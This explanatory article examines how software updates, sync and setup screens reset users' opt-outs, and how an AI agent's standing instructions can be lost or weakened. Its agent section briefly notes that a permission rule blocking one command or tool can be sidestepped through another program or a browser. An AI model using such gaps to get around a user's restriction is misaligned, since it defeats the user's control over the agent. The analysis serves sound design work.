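# Settings that turn themselves back on, and how to make a user's opt-out last in software and AI agents

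## What a user override is and where it is stored

Apple released iOS 18.3.2 in March 2025. iPhone users who had switched off Apple Intelligence, the company's package of AI features, found it on again after installing the update. *PSA* (2025), a notice on the Apple news site MacRumors, reports that a welcome screen offered them only a "Continue" button, and that tapping it turned the features on.

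The *default* is the value a setting has when the user has chosen nothing; for Apple Intelligence it was "on". An *override* is a value or instruction the user has chosen in place of the default. An *opt-out* is an override that refuses a feature, a use of data or a behaviour. A *silent reset* is the loss or reversal of an override without notice to the user, and a *re-prompt* is a request for a choice the user has already made. The iPhone case falls between a silent reset and a re-prompt. A screen did appear, so the change was not wholly silent, but the screen gave users no way to refuse again.

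A *durable override* stays in force until the user changes it or its stated scope ends. Scope matters because some choices are meant to lapse. An override that mutes notifications for a week is still durable if notifications return on the eighth day.

Defaults and overrides can look identical on the screen. In April 2024, the blogging service Micro.blog added a single account-wide switch for all its AI features. *New AI global setting*, by the service's founder, Reece (2024), explains that the switch started "off" for existing users, unless they had already used one of the AI features, and "on" for anyone who joined from that day. An existing user could therefore see "off" without having made a choice, while another might have turned the switch off on purpose. If the service stores only the word "off", it can't tell these two users apart and will treat them alike when it changes the default.

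### Why defaults matter

Most people leave most settings alone. *Do users change their settings?* (Spool, 2011) describes an informal survey from the early years of personal computing, in which a research group asked Microsoft Word users to send in their settings files. Several hundred did, and fewer than 5% had changed any of the 150 or more settings. Programmers and designers were the exception, and had often changed more than 40% of them. Autosave was off by default because a programmer had filled the file with zeroes as a placeholder, zero meant "off", and nobody ever supplied the intended values. The users whom the group interviewed assumed that Microsoft had a good reason for turning it off. The respondents were volunteers, and people who can find and email a configuration file are probably more at ease with settings than the average user.

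Controlled research on other kinds of decisions supports the same conclusion. Madrian and Shea found in 2001 that 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when the employer preselected it, compared with 50% when the employer did not. In an experiment on organ donation, 82% of participants agreed to donate when donation was the default and 42% when it was not. When neither option was preselected, 79% agreed, so the default against donating accounted for nearly all of the difference. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports both results and cautions that later studies found smaller and less consistent effects.

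The best overall estimate comes from Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson, who pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. They report an average effect of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations in a summary from Columbia Business School. If half of a group would choose an option that wasn't preselected, an effect of that size would raise the share to about three quarters when it was. Several of the studies found no significant effect, and two found that preselecting an option made people less likely to choose it.

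A person whose opt-out disappears has already made a choice, unlike the people in the retirement plan and organ donation examples. A field experiment on web search comes closer to that situation. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) changed the default search engine of Google users to Bing. Many did not switch back, which the researchers consider consistent with inattention. Some may have stayed because they liked Bing, since Google users whom the researchers paid to try it came to think better of it, and many preferred to keep using it. Still, the result suggests that a company can reverse a user's choice and expect many people to leave the new value in place, so their inaction is weak evidence that they agree with it.

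*Users' Activity Logs* (2026), a study of the records that Google keeps of people's activity, found that most participants had kept the default privacy settings. Google turns on two of these records, Web & App Activity and YouTube History, by default. The study also cites research in which people who used a privacy interface with preloaded values understood their choices less well than people who set each value themselves.

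### An override is a record

A user's choice persists only as a record, such as a value in a file, a row in a company's database, or a sentence in a chat. The override works as long as that record exists and the software or AI agent still reads and applies it.

Deleting the record ends the override, and so does removing the code that reads it. Earlier versions of macOS, the operating system of Apple's computers, had one switch that turned off all of Apple Intelligence. The version Apple released in September 2026 has no such switch, as Heer (2026) points out in *Apple*. Even if a machine still stores the user's "off" setting, there is no longer a single switch for it to control.

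An override is durable if it survives updates and covers what the user meant, if the software doesn't wear the user down by asking repeatedly, and if the user can check the override.

Survival is the most obvious of these, and changes to software often threaten it. An update can rewrite the settings, a new phone may start from the factory values, and a company can replace the AI model behind a product while keeping the product's name. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, writes in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that every update seems to bring new AI features. Each new feature has its own default, and an opt-out that names only the old features does not cover it.

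Apple now documents separate controls on the Mac for Siri, for summaries of messages, emails and notifications, for suggested replies, for voicemail suggestions, and for several other features. A user who wants "no AI" and turns off four of them has four working overrides, but the other features stay on. Separate controls do help someone who wants only the email summaries. A design that served both users would keep the individual controls and add one switch that turns off all the features, including any released later.

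Asking repeatedly defeats an override without changing the stored record. Vargas (2026), in *Every app on my phone has decided I need AI*, complains about apps that keep offering AI features to people who keep dismissing them. This practice favours the company, because each refusal lasts only until the next prompt, while a single acceptance, perhaps accidental, is usually treated as final. When the timing or layout of the prompts steers users towards a choice they would not otherwise make, the design is a *dark pattern*. Asking again is reasonable when the feature has changed in a way the user's earlier answer did not cover, for example when it used to run on the phone and begins to send data to a company's servers.

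It can be hard to check what an AI setting actually turns off. In October 2026 Microsoft was testing a switch for the on-device AI features of its Edge browser, and Vivek (2026), in *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge's AI*, noted that it was unclear exactly what the switch turned off. A month earlier, the security researcher Dormann (2026) went through the new iPhone settings and could not work out whether the older version of Siri with its usual permissions involved more or less AI than the new version with every permission refused. If a specialist cannot tell from the settings page what is in force, an ordinary user is unlikely to notice a silent reset.

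### AI agents

The same four tests apply to AI agents, but an agent has more places to store an override, and some of them work very differently from a switch.

A *language model* is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. In ordinary use, conversations don't change the weights. The model works only from its weights and the text it receives, and it can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. Instructions, earlier messages, documents and the results of previous steps all share this space. A chatbot seems to follow a conversation because its software sends the earlier messages back to the model with each new one.

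An *AI agent* is a language model that acts through *tools*, such as email or a file system, over many steps. Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a supplier. The surrounding software puts the user's request, the supplier's message and a description of the available tools into the context window. The model writes a request to use the email tool, with a recipient and a text. The software sends the email, then puts the result into the context window so that the model can base its next step on it.

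Two further components personalise an agent. *Long-term memory* consists of facts and preferences that the agent stores outside the model and reads back in later sessions. An *adapter* is a small set of trained weights that a developer adds to a base model without retraining the whole model, for example to match one user's habits.

A *standing instruction* is a user's rule about how an agent must act that applies beyond the current step, such as "Show me the draft before you send any email." It overrides what the agent would otherwise do, which is to finish the task. It is also an opt-out, because the user is refusing a specific behaviour. In the supplier example, the instruction can take effect at two points. The model can follow it by presenting a draft instead of requesting the email tool, or the software can hold the model's request until the user approves it.

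### Where the record can live

The table follows that one instruction through eight places.

| Place | What "show me the draft before you send any email" becomes there | Who can change it | What threatens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device setting | A switch in the mail app, "Ask before sending", with its value in a file on the phone or laptop | The user; the app's maker, through an update; an administrator, on a work device | An update that resets or drops the value; a reinstallation; a new device |
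| Account setting | The same switch, with its value on the provider's servers, so that it applies on every device where the user signs in | The user; the provider | A redesign that removes or splits the switch; a second account |
| Permission rule outside the model | A rule that makes the agent's software stop and ask before it runs the email tool | The user; an administrator; whoever can edit the settings file | A conflicting rule that takes precedence; a mode that skips prompts; a new tool that the rule does not name |
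| Instruction file | A line of text that the software loads into the context window when a session begins | Anyone with write access to the file, sometimes including the agent | An edit; a session that starts in another folder and never loads the file; a model that does not follow the line |
| Conversation | A sentence that the user typed some time ago | The user, with a new message; the software that manages the context window | The end of the session; compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter summary |
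| Long-term memory | A note such as "Prefers to review emails first" | The agent; the provider; the user, if the product displays its notes | A rewrite that weakens or merges the note; a search that fails to retrieve it |
| Adapter | A learned tendency to present drafts, with no sentence that states the rule | Whoever trains the adapter; the user only indirectly, through the examples that go into training | A new base model that the adapter does not fit; further training |
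| Model weights | A general tendency to check before sending, the same for every user of the model | The developer | Retraining; replacement by another model |

Ordinary code checks a device setting, an account setting or a permission rule. If the value is present and the code consults it, the email is held, whatever the model has written. An instruction file, a conversation or a memory note works only if the instruction is still in what the model reads (*retention*) and the model obeys it (*compliance*). A summary may have dropped the sentence about drafts, or the model may send the email even though the sentence is still there. The user sees the same unwanted email in both cases, but a retention failure calls for better storage, while a compliance failure calls for a better model or a check outside it.

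When an override is stored in an adapter or the model's own weights, nobody can open the file and read the rule. A developer can test for it by giving the model a hundred email tasks and counting how often it presents a draft. Of the eight places an override can be stored, these two are the hardest to check and leave the user least able to correct a mistake.

The memory note in the table, "Prefers to review emails first", turns the user's condition into a preference, which an agent can weigh against other things, such as a deadline. This loss is subtler because a reader would probably still call the note accurate. The original wording also has a gap, because an agent could follow it literally by displaying a draft and sending it one second later. Most people who write such a sentence mean that the email should wait for their approval.

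A permission rule closes that gap, because the software can refuse to proceed without an answer, but the rule covers only what it names. In Claude Code, an agent for programmers, each rule gives the name of a tool and, optionally, a pattern in parentheses, according to its developer, Anthropic. A sample settings file from Anthropic forbids the agent to run commands that begin with "curl", a common program for transferring data over the internet. A command that used another program for the same job would not match that pattern. Similarly, a rule that guards the email tool does not stop an agent from opening a web browser and sending the message from the user's webmail page.

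Users can put the instruction in several places at once, which protects against the loss of any one record, but the records may then conflict. For Claude Code, Anthropic documents a fixed order of precedence that determines which value applies when two settings files disagree. The file that holds a setting also determines whom it applies to, and an employer can impose managed settings that an employee cannot change. There is usually no such rule for conflicts between a sentence in the conversation and a note in long-term memory, so the model has to decide which to follow.

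Permission prompts bring back the problem of repeated asking, now caused by the user's own override. Someone who wants to see every draft will face a prompt for every email. Claude Code's prompts include the answer "Yes, don't ask again". According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the effect of that answer depends on the type of tool. If an email agent offered the same answer, a user approving the thirtieth routine reply of the day could cancel the whole instruction with one keystroke, and might not remember doing so until the agent sent an email they would have stopped.

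## How a software update undoes a user's choice

An update usually replaces a program's code but keeps the user's settings file, so the new code has to interpret settings that older code wrote. If it finds no value for a setting, it applies the default without an error message, because an empty entry is normal. Many silent resets start this way. In other cases, the update restores a removed app, shows a setup screen that writes new values, or makes the program follow a value stored on a server.

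### Settings migration

*Settings migration* is the step in an update that carries old settings into the new version. Suppose a mail app has a setting for suggested replies with the values "never", "ask" and "always", and the next version replaces it with an on/off switch. The migration code turns "always" into "on" and "never" into "off". If the programmer forgot to handle "ask", users who chose it get the new version's default. If the programmer forgot the whole setting, everyone gets the default. The old values may stay in the settings file, but no code reads them.

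Code that migrates settings during an update can also copy too much. Chromium's *Prefs*, a developer guide from the open-source project behind Google Chrome, describes several layers of values that the browser checks in a fixed order. An employer's policy comes first, followed by parental controls, extensions, command-line options, the user's own choice, an employer's recommendation and finally the default. Migration code that reads the current value gets it from the highest-priority layer that has one. If the code then saves that value as the user's own, it can record an employer's rule as the employee's choice or turn a default into an override that nobody chose. The guide therefore tells developers to copy only from the user's layer.

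Chromium's developers delete migration code after one year, so a browser that has gone unused for eighteen months could miss the migration.

### A changed default

Suppose a photo app has AI captions that are off by default. Ana has never opened the settings. Ben turned captions on. Chloe turned them on, disliked them and turned them off again. An update then changes the default to on.

The result depends on what the app stored. If it stored only "on" or "off", the company can handle existing users in two ways, both shown in the table. The last two columns show an app that stores one of three states: unset, explicitly on or explicitly off.

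| User | Stored as on/off | If the update leaves stored values alone | If the update turns every "off" into "on" | Stored as three states | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who never chose | Off | Off | On | Unset | On |
| Ben, who chose on | On | On | On | On | On |
| Chloe, who chose off | Off | Off | On, against her choice | Off | Off |

If the file stores only "on" or "off", the company can't give Ana the new default without overriding Chloe's choice. It can either leave both settings alone, so that the new default reaches only new users, or change both. With a third state for users who haven't chosen, the update changes only Ana's captions.

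According to Mozilla's *libpref*, the documentation of Firefox's settings store, the browser saves only the values that differ from the default. When a user sets a value back to the default, Firefox normally deletes the user's entry. Chloe's final "off" would erase her record and leave her in the same state as Ana. The new default would then apply to her, even though the update did not change her settings file.

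In 2015, Mozilla let developers mark a setting as "sticky", so that Firefox keeps the user's value even when it matches the default (Hammond, 2015, *support 'sticky' preferences*). One test in that change sets a value to "false" where the default is also "false", and checks that the browser still counts it as the user's choice. Developers have to mark the setting before the user makes the choice, because marking it later can't restore an entry that Firefox has already deleted.

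Windows stores an organisation's policy on backing up settings as enabled, disabled or "Not Configured". In *Windows settings backup policy is becoming a new default* (2026), a notice to administrators, Microsoft announced that version 26H2 of Windows 11 would switch backup from off to on only where the policy was "Not Configured". Computers explicitly set to "disabled" would keep that setting. The change also excludes countries where the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large technology platforms, applies. An administrator who wanted to keep the old default had to set the policy to "disabled" before the update arrived, even though backup was already off. The weakness of the three-state method is that it protects only people who have recorded a choice, and someone who is happy with the default has little reason to record one.

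### Renamed, split and retired switches

Sometimes an update keeps the user's setting, but the new version no longer reads it. Hertzog (2010), in *Correctly renaming a conffile in Debian package maintainer scripts*, gives the example of a program whose configuration file is renamed from foo.conf to bar.conf. Unless the update moves the user's edits to bar.conf, the program reads the default values there, and the edits remain unused in foo.conf.

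When an update replaces one switch with several, the developer has to decide how to carry over a user's "off". Turning off every new switch comes closest to what someone who refused the whole package wanted. If the developer turns off only one and leaves the rest at their defaults, most of the package comes back on. Apple dropped the Mac's single switch for Apple Intelligence in 2026, which raises this problem for everyone who had used it.

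A master switch can also fail to cover features added later, because each new feature must include code to check the switch. In 2026, the code editor VS Code credited Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, as co-author of work by programmers who had turned off the editor's AI features. A VS Code developer quoted in FreeBSD Forums' *VS Code inserting 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' into commits regardless of usage* acknowledged that the editor should never have added the credit when AI features were off.

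A retired setting can stay in a program for a long time. Mozilla mentions a Firefox preference that went unused for 17 years. If a user had changed it during that time, the browser would have accepted the new value, but the change would have had no effect.

### Removed apps that come back

A missing app looks the same whether someone removed it or never had it, so software that is supposed to keep a set of apps complete will install any that are missing. To prevent this, the software needs a *removal marker* (engineers call it a tombstone), which is a stored record that someone deliberately removed something.

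Windows keeps a list of "provisioned" apps, which every user of the computer is supposed to have. Microsoft's *MSIX Per-User vs All Users* (2026) explains that each time someone signs in, Windows compares the list with that person's apps and adds the missing ones before the desktop appears. Administrators who want to remove an app for everyone therefore have to take it off the list first. If they delete the app first, Windows may add it again before they change the list. Windows can restore an app quickly because removing it does not always delete its files. Microsoft's *Remove Is Not Uninstall* (2026) explains that the files stay on the disk while anything else, such as another user's account, still refers to them.

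For its first two years, Windows 10 kept no lasting record of removed apps. In August 2016, Microsoft acknowledged in *Windows 10 1607*, a post for administrators, that apps they had removed, such as Xbox and Sports, came back with that year's large update, no matter how they installed the update. The post offered workarounds, including a script that removed the apps again every time the computer started.

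The next month, Microsoft promised in *Announcing Windows 10 Insider Preview Build 14926 for PC and Mobile* (2016), a note on a test version, that updates would not reinstall built-in apps the user had uninstalled. Three weeks later, in *Announcing Windows 10 Insider Preview Build 14942 for PC* (2016), it extended the promise to apps that an administrator had taken off the list, unless the user had since reinstalled them.

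When version 1703 brought the new mechanism to the public in spring 2017, some people found that their removed apps had returned again. A Microsoft employee explained in Microsoft Tech Community's *What's new in Windows 10 version 1703 for the IT Pro* (2017) that the previous version lacked the mechanism, so it could protect only upgrades from 1703 onwards. A removal marker can't cover apps removed before the software began recording removals. Administrators had to wait until the next large update for Windows to stop reinstalling apps they had removed, according to Microsoft Tech Community's *Retaining Removed Pre-Provisioned AppX Packages Across Feature Updates* (2017).

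When an administrator removes an app, Windows records the removal in the registry, the database where it keeps its settings. Winaero's *Prevent Windows 10 Installing Unwanted Apps* locates the record in a key named "Deprovisioned", which has one entry per app. Softpedia's *Keep your system clean of apps you don’t need* (2018) quotes Microsoft's support document, which explains that the entry marks the app as one that Windows should not reinstall or update at the next upgrade. The entry applies only to accounts created later, so the person who was signed in at the time keeps the app. At first, Windows failed to write the entry when an administrator removed an app from a copy of Windows that wasn't running, as companies do when they prepare a standard installation for many computers. The Windows Club reports that Microsoft fixed this in version 1803.

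Organisations now have a stronger tool, a policy that lists apps to remove and keeps each one off the computer until an administrator clears its entry (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft later extended the policy from a fixed selection to any preinstalled app in the Windows package format (*Dynamically remove apps from managed Windows 11 devices*, 2026). The policy works only on the Enterprise and Education editions. People with other editions have less control. In reply to Alex P's *How do I completely get rid of copilot, and stop it reappearing?* (2025), a Microsoft forum moderator wrote that updates or the Microsoft Store could reinstall Copilot after a user removed it.

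### Setup screens

A program that shows a welcome screen has to record that the user has seen it. Firefox, for example, stores a value for each completed part of its welcome tour. When an update adds a new screen, no such record exists for it, so it appears for everyone, including people who answered the same question years ago.

A user's choices may still be intact when the screen appears after an update. They are lost when the user presses the button and the program overwrites them with the screen's values. On the iPhones that turned Apple Intelligence back on, "Continue" was the only button.

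Users who click straight through an update's privacy screen can lose their opt-outs if it opens with the company's recommended settings instead of their current choices. *Tom's Hardware* found that a 2017 Windows update reset its reporter's privacy settings to the defaults, although Microsoft had said it would respect earlier decisions. Its article *Windows 10 Creators Update Privacy Settings Differ Based On Upgrade Path* explains that people who installed the update early with a separate tool saw Microsoft's recommended settings, while people who waited for the normal update would see their current choices.

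### Sync, plan changes and server-side switches

Account sync copies settings between a user's devices, so a value from one device can replace a choice made on another. Suppose the sync service keeps the newest value, and a new laptop uploads its factory settings as though the user had chosen them. Those settings are now the newest, so they overwrite an older "off" on every other device. A service can avoid this by uploading only explicit choices, which requires the three states from the photo app.

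Syncing settings between devices that run different versions causes another problem, because the same setting may mean different things on each. For that reason, Mozilla syncs only about 70 Firefox preferences by default and advises against syncing any whose meaning might change. Chromium developers must stop syncing a setting before they delete it, because otherwise the deletion would spread to devices with an older version of the browser, where the setting still works.

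Switching plans can undo a user's opt-out. If a provider stores privacy settings separately for personal and business plans, someone who switches from personal to business starts with the business plan's settings. Their opt-out is still saved, but only under the personal plan, which they no longer use.

With a server-side switch, the company changes a value on its own computers and the app applies it the next time it connects. The user installs nothing, and there may be no recent update to explain the change. The local "off" can remain in the file and on the screen but have no effect. Chromium's layers also let an employer's policy override the user's choice, but the browser typically greys out the control, so the user can see that someone else has set it.

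### Debian's rule

Debian, a volunteer-run version of the Linux operating system, has a general rule against losses of this kind in its packaging policy, which sets requirements for the people who prepare programs for the system (package maintainers). The 1999 text, in *Rewrite of "Configuration files" section*, requires that "local changes must be preserved during a package upgrade".

Debian's installation program, dpkg, can apply the rule automatically. It compares the configuration file from the old version, the one from the new version, and the one on the user's machine. For the old file, dpkg stores only a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. If the user's file gives a different code, someone has edited it. Debian's *Configuration file handling (from old Packaging Manual)* describes what dpkg does next.

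| Has the maintainer changed the default file? | What has the user done? | What dpkg does |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing | Leaves the file alone |
| No | Edited it | Keeps the user's version |
| Yes | Nothing | Installs the new version and displays a message |
| Yes | Edited it | Asks the user to resolve the difference |
| Yes or no | Deleted it | Does not put it back on its own |

The stored checksum also serves as a removal marker, because it lets dpkg tell a file that the user deleted from one that was never there. Debian respects the deletion because, with some programs, a missing file has an effect that is hard to achieve any other way. In 2002, though, a Debian developer wrote on a project mailing list that they saw good arguments both for and against treating a deleted file as a choice.

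The rule protects a file only if the user has changed it, so it doesn't protect a deliberate choice that matches the old default. If the photo app kept its caption setting in such a file, Chloe would lose her choice here too. After she switches captions on and off again, her file is identical to the original, so dpkg installs the new default. She would at least see a message. She could also protect her setting by adding a comment line to the file, since any edit changes the checksum, and dpkg would then ask her before replacing it.

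The comparison covers whole files, so a user who has edited one line is prompted even when the maintainer has changed a different one. These prompts can be tiresome for someone who runs many programs, but they are safer than a silent reset. When a new version no longer uses a configuration file, the upgrade may delete it if it contains no local changes, as Allbery (2010) clarified in *Explicitly say obsolete configuration files may be removed*.

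### When a reset is justified

Some old values shouldn't survive an update. A bug may have written a wrong value, or the new version of the program may be unable to read the configuration file's old format. Debian allows maintainers to repair an installed configuration file in such cases, but warns them to take great care, since the user may have edited the file to fix the same problem.

Security can justify overriding a choice that the user actually made. For example, a user may have enabled an outdated encryption method years ago so that an old printer would work. If attackers can now break that method, the user faces a greater risk than the one they accepted, and an update can reasonably disable it. The update should leave the user's other settings unchanged.

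Many security changes don't need to override a user's choice. Microsoft's *Registry key updates for Secure Boot* describes a setting that controls automatic updates to Secure Boot, which checks that a computer starts up only with trusted software. A computer is included in the updates if the setting's value is 0 or missing, and left out if it is 1. Everyone who hasn't made a choice gets the protection, and an organisation that needs to test the change first can opt out.

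When an update changes what a setting does, the company should treat "on" and "off" differently. If voice typing moves from the phone to a server, the company needs to prompt only the people who turned it on. People who turned it off refused even the more private version, so their choice can stand. If voice typing moves from the server to the phone, the company can tell the people who turned it off about the improvement and leave it off.

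In each of these cases, the user needs a notice that gives the setting's name, its old and new values, the reason for the change and how to change it back, if that is still possible. "We've updated your privacy settings" isn't enough, because users can't tell from it what to check. For an ordinary change, the notice should come first. Microsoft did this with the Windows backup policy, telling administrators which computers the new default would affect and how to refuse it. An urgent security fix may have to come before the notice, because an early announcement could help attackers. The program should then keep a copy of the old value so that the notice can include what the update changed.

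## Recorded cases, from Windows 10 to ChatGPT

When an update accidentally resets users' settings, nobody can announce it in advance, and companies don't always announce it afterwards. The public record of silent resets is therefore patchy, with a few admissions, some tests by journalists and a larger number of complaints.

A company's admission is the best evidence that a reset happened, though the company decides what to reveal about the reset's scale and cause. Journalists who reproduce a reset on their own devices show that an update can cause it, at least on the models they tested. A complaint from one user is much weaker evidence, because people forget what they chose, press buttons without reading them, or change a setting on one account and later look at another.

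### Windows 10 in November 2015

Microsoft released version 1511, the first large update to Windows 10, in November 2015. Some people who installed it lost their choices for four settings, which Microsoft named in a support note. One was the advertising ID, a code that lets apps recognise the same user and tailor adverts. Another, background apps, controls which apps may run when nobody is using them. The other two were SmartScreen Filter, which checks websites and downloads for known dangers, and "Sync with devices", which lets apps exchange information with wireless devices that the user has not paired with the computer.

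Microsoft wrote that the problem could have affected "an extremely small number of people", but gave no figure or cause. It fixed the fault in another update, apologised, and promised to help restore people's earlier settings over the following days. Anyone who wanted to check sooner had to look through three pages of the privacy settings.

The fix protected people who had not yet installed version 1511, and the restoration helped those who had. Neither could take back any information an app had read while a setting was on, such as someone's advertising ID. The promise to restore the settings suggests that the old values still existed somewhere and that the new version had failed to carry them over, although Microsoft did not confirm this.

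Resetting SmartScreen may have made some people safer, because the filter blocks malicious downloads, but it still reversed their decision to turn the filter off. Some people turn it off because it sends Microsoft information about the sites and files they open.

### Siri recordings in 2021

Apple's setting "Improve Siri & Dictation" lets the company keep and review recordings of what people dictate or say to Siri, its voice assistant. iOS 15, released in September 2021, contained a bug that turned the setting on for some people who had refused. Apple said the bug affected a small portion of devices, according to iMore, a news site that covers Apple.

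The bug became public about five months later, after the technology site ZDNet noticed that a test version of iOS 15.4 asked users again whether they wanted to share their recordings. Apple then confirmed that it was asking because of an earlier bug, according to Tom's Guide's *Your iPhone may have been recording your Siri chats without permission*.

Apple had known about the problem for some time and, according to MacRumors' *iOS 15.4 Beta 2 Fixes Bug* (2022), had already turned the setting off for "many" Siri users with iOS 15.2, released in December. Malwarebytes' *Apple accidentally kept some Siri recordings from iPhones, even for opted-out users* (2022) reports that users learned of the problem only when the later test version asked for permission again.

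Apple also said, in a statement quoted by Cult of Mac, that it had stopped reviewing audio from the affected devices and was deleting it. That goes further than Microsoft's repair in 2015, although deletion can't help if a reviewer has already listened to a recording.

Apple turned the setting off for "many" users, which is odd if the bug affected only a small portion of devices. Apple may have been unable to distinguish users who had agreed to share recordings from those the bug had opted in, because both groups now had the same stored value. In that case, turning the setting off for a larger group and asking again was the cautious choice, because people who wanted to share could agree again with one tap, while people who had refused would otherwise have kept sending their recordings.

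The new prompt was a poor substitute for a notice, however, because iPhones typically ask the same question after every software update, according to Cult of Mac. A user who saw it in iOS 15.4 had no reason to suspect that their previous answer had been lost or that Apple had kept recordings in the meantime.

### Apple Intelligence in early 2025

The reset that iPhone users reported in March 2025 was the second in two months. Apple Intelligence was originally off until the user turned it on. In January, iOS 18.3 and macOS 15.3 changed the default to on but left it off for people who had already turned it off, according to *iOS 18.3.1 and macOS 15.3.1*, an article on the German technology news site heise online.

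In February, Apple released iOS 18.3.1 and macOS 15.3.1, two small updates with important security fixes. Jeff Johnson, a software developer, collected early complaints that they had turned Apple Intelligence on. Some came from people who had never activated it, and others from people who had switched it off, the only group to lose an override.

MacRumors then tested the updates on a Mac mini, two iPhones and an iPad, all with the features turned off beforehand (*Apple's Latest Updates Re-Enable Apple Intelligence on Some Devices*). The update turned the features back on only on the Mac mini, which was also the only device to display a welcome screen for Apple Intelligence. The screen lacked the usual "Set Up Later" option. Editors at Mac & i, heise online's Apple magazine, saw the same reversal on their own devices and also found that they could only press "Continue".

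Four devices are too few to estimate how many people the update affected, but they do show that the reset happened. The comparison also suggests that the setup screen caused it. iOS 18.3 and macOS 15.3 had kept the same choice a few weeks earlier, so Apple's software could evidently store and apply an opt-out.

Turning Apple Intelligence back on also affected storage, because it downloads its language models to the device, where they took up as much as 7 GB. Users could turn the features off again in the settings, but refusing the update to avoid the reset would have left them without its security fixes.

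Users reported resets again in March, after installing iOS 18.3.2. As in February, not every device was affected, according to heise online's *Apple Intelligence*. The coverage includes no explanation from Apple for either round and no announcement of a fix. Heise online left open whether the February resets were a bug or deliberate.

### Copilot in 2025

The evidence about Copilot is thinner. Tkachenko's *Windows Copilot now ignores its turn off policy* reports two complaints from 2025, each from a single user.

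The first came from a programmer who used Copilot in VS Code, but only in certain windows. Some of the code belonged to clients who had not agreed to share it with other companies. The programmer wrote on the code-hosting site GitHub that Copilot had turned itself on in every open window. Some of the files contained passwords, keys and certificates, and the programmer could not tell whether Copilot had sent them to anyone.

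This override allowed Copilot in some windows and blocked it in others, a choice that a single on/off switch can't store. Tkachenko doesn't say what caused the change. A faulty update, a synced setting or a mistake by the programmer would all fit the description.

The second user had turned Copilot off in Windows with Group Policy, the system that administrators use to enforce settings, and found it on again. Tkachenko relayed that the likely cause in this case was a change in how Microsoft built Copilot into Windows 11, since the old policy did not apply to the new app. Users had to remove the new app with a command-line tool.

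Tkachenko's article includes no reply from Microsoft to either complaint. The explanation for the Windows case is plausible because it matches a known way for a setting to stop working, but a single report can't show how many computers were affected. The only evidence for the VS Code case is the programmer's account.

### iOS 27 and macOS 27

In September 2026, Apple released iOS 27 and macOS 27 without the main switch for Apple Intelligence. People who had used that switch to turn everything off found features on again after upgrading. *I Said No and Apple Said Yes* (Tsai, 2026) quotes and discusses a widely shared post by the web developer David Bushell, who had turned off "Apple Intelligence & Siri" on an earlier version of macOS. After upgrading, he had to turn Siri off again, and several Siri processes still kept running.

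Bushell's post also wrongly claimed that macOS had been sending personal data to Apple every 15 minutes. A commenter on the discussion site Hacker News explained that Bushell had misread the setting for the Apple Intelligence Report. The report lists the requests a user's Mac has sent to Apple's servers, and the "15 minutes" option sets the period it covers. Turning the report off does not reduce what Apple receives.

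Tsai, a Mac developer who collects such posts on his blog, repeated Bushell's claim about nine days after the correction became public. A reader pointed out the correction, and Tsai added it the next day. He noted that Apple's description of the report had been confusing and that Bushell's main complaint was still valid. Bushell had lost a choice he had made explicitly, and Tsai saw no option to stop the Mac from sending data to Private Cloud Compute, the servers Apple uses for some AI requests.

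People had complained about the missing switch well before the release. *Mandatory Apple Intelligence* (Tsai, 2026) collects posts starting in June, when testers of the first beta reported that they could no longer turn off Apple Intelligence as a whole. The technology writer Rodrigo Ghedin objected that the AI models took up several gigabytes of storage and left less memory for other programs.

John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog *Daring Fireball*, was sceptical of the demand for a switch and compared it to asking for a way to turn off Spotlight, Apple's built-in search. The comparison is partly fair if many other functions now use AI. Apple had built its new Siri into Spotlight, and Brandon Vigliarolo complained in *The Register* that pressing Enter after a search now made Siri write an answer, while an ordinary web search took several more steps. Switching off everything that uses AI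 would therefore change how the system's search works, which some users might not expect.

Tsai replied that people can turn Spotlight off. A Mac user can disable both the search window and the index behind it, except on some backup disks, and Tsai considers that a good thing. So Gruber's example shows that even a basic part of the system can have an off switch.

In October, Gruber himself wrote that two groups had good reasons to remove the features. The first was people whose Macs have only 256 or 512 GB of storage, where a dozen gigabytes or more is a meaningful amount. The second was institutions with rules against AI. They were refusing to install macOS 27 until they could remove Apple Intelligence, so they could not buy new Macs that run only that version.

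By then, other developers had built the control that Apple had left out. The programmer Om Lahore released RemoveMacAI, which turns the features off and deletes their models. It uses restrictions that Apple provides for managed computers, and forces the settings that those restrictions don't cover. macOS would otherwise download the deleted models again, so the tool redirects each download to an address on the Mac where nothing responds. If the tool works as Lahore describes, Apple could offer a similar control without dismantling Spotlight.

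The argument about Spotlight concerns whether a single switch should exist, not what Apple should have done for people who had already used one. The upgrade could have carried their "off" over to the separate controls. On an iPhone, one way to block the new writing assistance is through Screen Time, the settings parents use to restrict a child's phone. Few people who had turned off Apple Intelligence would think to look there, and those who did would first have to turn on a group of restrictions that is off by default.

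Neither of Tsai's posts includes an explanation from Apple. On 20 November, he was still adding links to guides for disabling the features.

### ChatGPT's training switch

OpenAI trains its models on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, for example by turning off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. In September 2026, people reported on Hacker News that this setting had come back on. The fullest account is The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an unsigned article on a site that documents harms from AI.

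The person who started the thread had turned the setting off more than once. The last time, they carefully noted when they did it, and later found it on again. Another user had turned it off the previous week and found it on that morning. A third found it on after renewing a subscription and updating the app. Others disagreed, and several, notably in the EU, wrote that their switch had stayed off for months or years.

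An OpenAI employee replied in the thread that the company takes "painstaking care" with people's privacy and goes well beyond its legal obligations, but did not explain the reports. OpenAI lets users opt out through the switch in the app or a request on its privacy portal. In a separate exchange at about the same time, the developer Edoardo Contente argued that having both made it look as if the switch alone might not be enough. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called that "flatly false" and said that the company respects an opt-out made in either place. OpenAI's documentation supports him, but his answer does not cover whether the switch stays off.

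The original poster's note is better evidence than memory alone, but it can't show that OpenAI's servers saved the change or that the poster later checked the same account. Many people were also checking their settings that week because of a public argument over whether OpenAI's models had learned from mathematicians' private chats. That may explain why so many reports appeared at once, and some of the switches could have been on for a long time.

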